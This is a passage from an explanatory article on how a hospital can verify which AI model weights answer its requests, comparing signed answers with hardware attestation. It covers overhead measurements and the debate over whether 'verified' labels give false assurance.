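| What the hospital wants to know | Signed answer (AEX) | Hardware report |
|---|---|---|
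| Does this answer belong to my request? | Yes, if the service is honest | Yes |
| Which weights produced it? | No | Yes, if the reviewed software hashes the weights it uses |
| Did the model receive hidden instructions? | No | The report fixes their digest, but the hospital can't read them |
| Is the answer medically correct? | No | No |

The check on the weights depends on the server software. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how this works when a company keeps its weights secret but publishes its server's source code. The hardware attests to the server program, the program hashes the weights, and the user trusts the hash because anyone can read the program. An auditing program in another isolated environment can test the same weights and certify their score. If the hash in that certificate matches the server's, the user knows that the model answering their questions is the one the auditor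 tested, but still has to judge whether the test was good.

The report must also belong to the machine at the other end of the connection. Otherwise a dishonest service could forward a genuine report from one server and send answers from another. Signing each request and answer prevents this, as does tying the report to the encrypted connection.

Duddu and He measured the overhead for three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Hashing the weights at startup took about a minute. In their question-answering test, a hardware report increased the running time by 0.07% to 0.13%. Signing with a key that the hardware had attested only once reduced the increase to 0.005% or less. These increases are far smaller than in Laminator's tests, which used tiny models. All the runs compared were inside the isolated environment, so the percentages exclude the environment's own overhead, which was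 up to 7% in earlier benchmarks.

### Does signing give false assurance?

A critic could object that a "verified" label makes people less careful. An administrator who sees a green mark beside triage-7b may assume that someone has found the model safe, when the gate has only matched some digests and keys.

The evidence for this objection is indirect. Patodiya's broken files show that a model can be exactly what its publisher intended and still be useless, and none of the registries in that study documented any functional testing. Google's check mark on Vertex AI stayed beside models even though strangers could take over their authors' names. Both cases show that a label can imply more than its check verifies. Neither shows how many users were misled, or whether they would have been more careful without the label.

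The hospital's gate would be clearer if it displayed "files match Northlake's release; evaluator reports 94%" instead of "verified". *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026), a company preprint without peer review, describes a tool for running models locally that similarly labels a successful digest check `integrity_only`. The tool doesn't sign its records of each run, and its documentation warns that they don't prove anything to a third party.

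Supporters of signing can reply that it was never meant to guarantee quality. It establishes who is responsible, since Northlake can't easily disown a statement it signed, and it speeds up the response to problems. If version 2.3 turns out to be dangerous, the hospital can search its load records for R and find every server that runs those exact files, even under different names.

Support for the claim that attestations help assign responsibility comes mainly from the mathematics of signatures, and a signature's weight in court depends on the contract and the judge. Attestations have helped with incident response in at least one real case, where they made the Ultralytics attack easier to reconstruct. That case involved ordinary software, and it doesn't show how much time the attestations saved.
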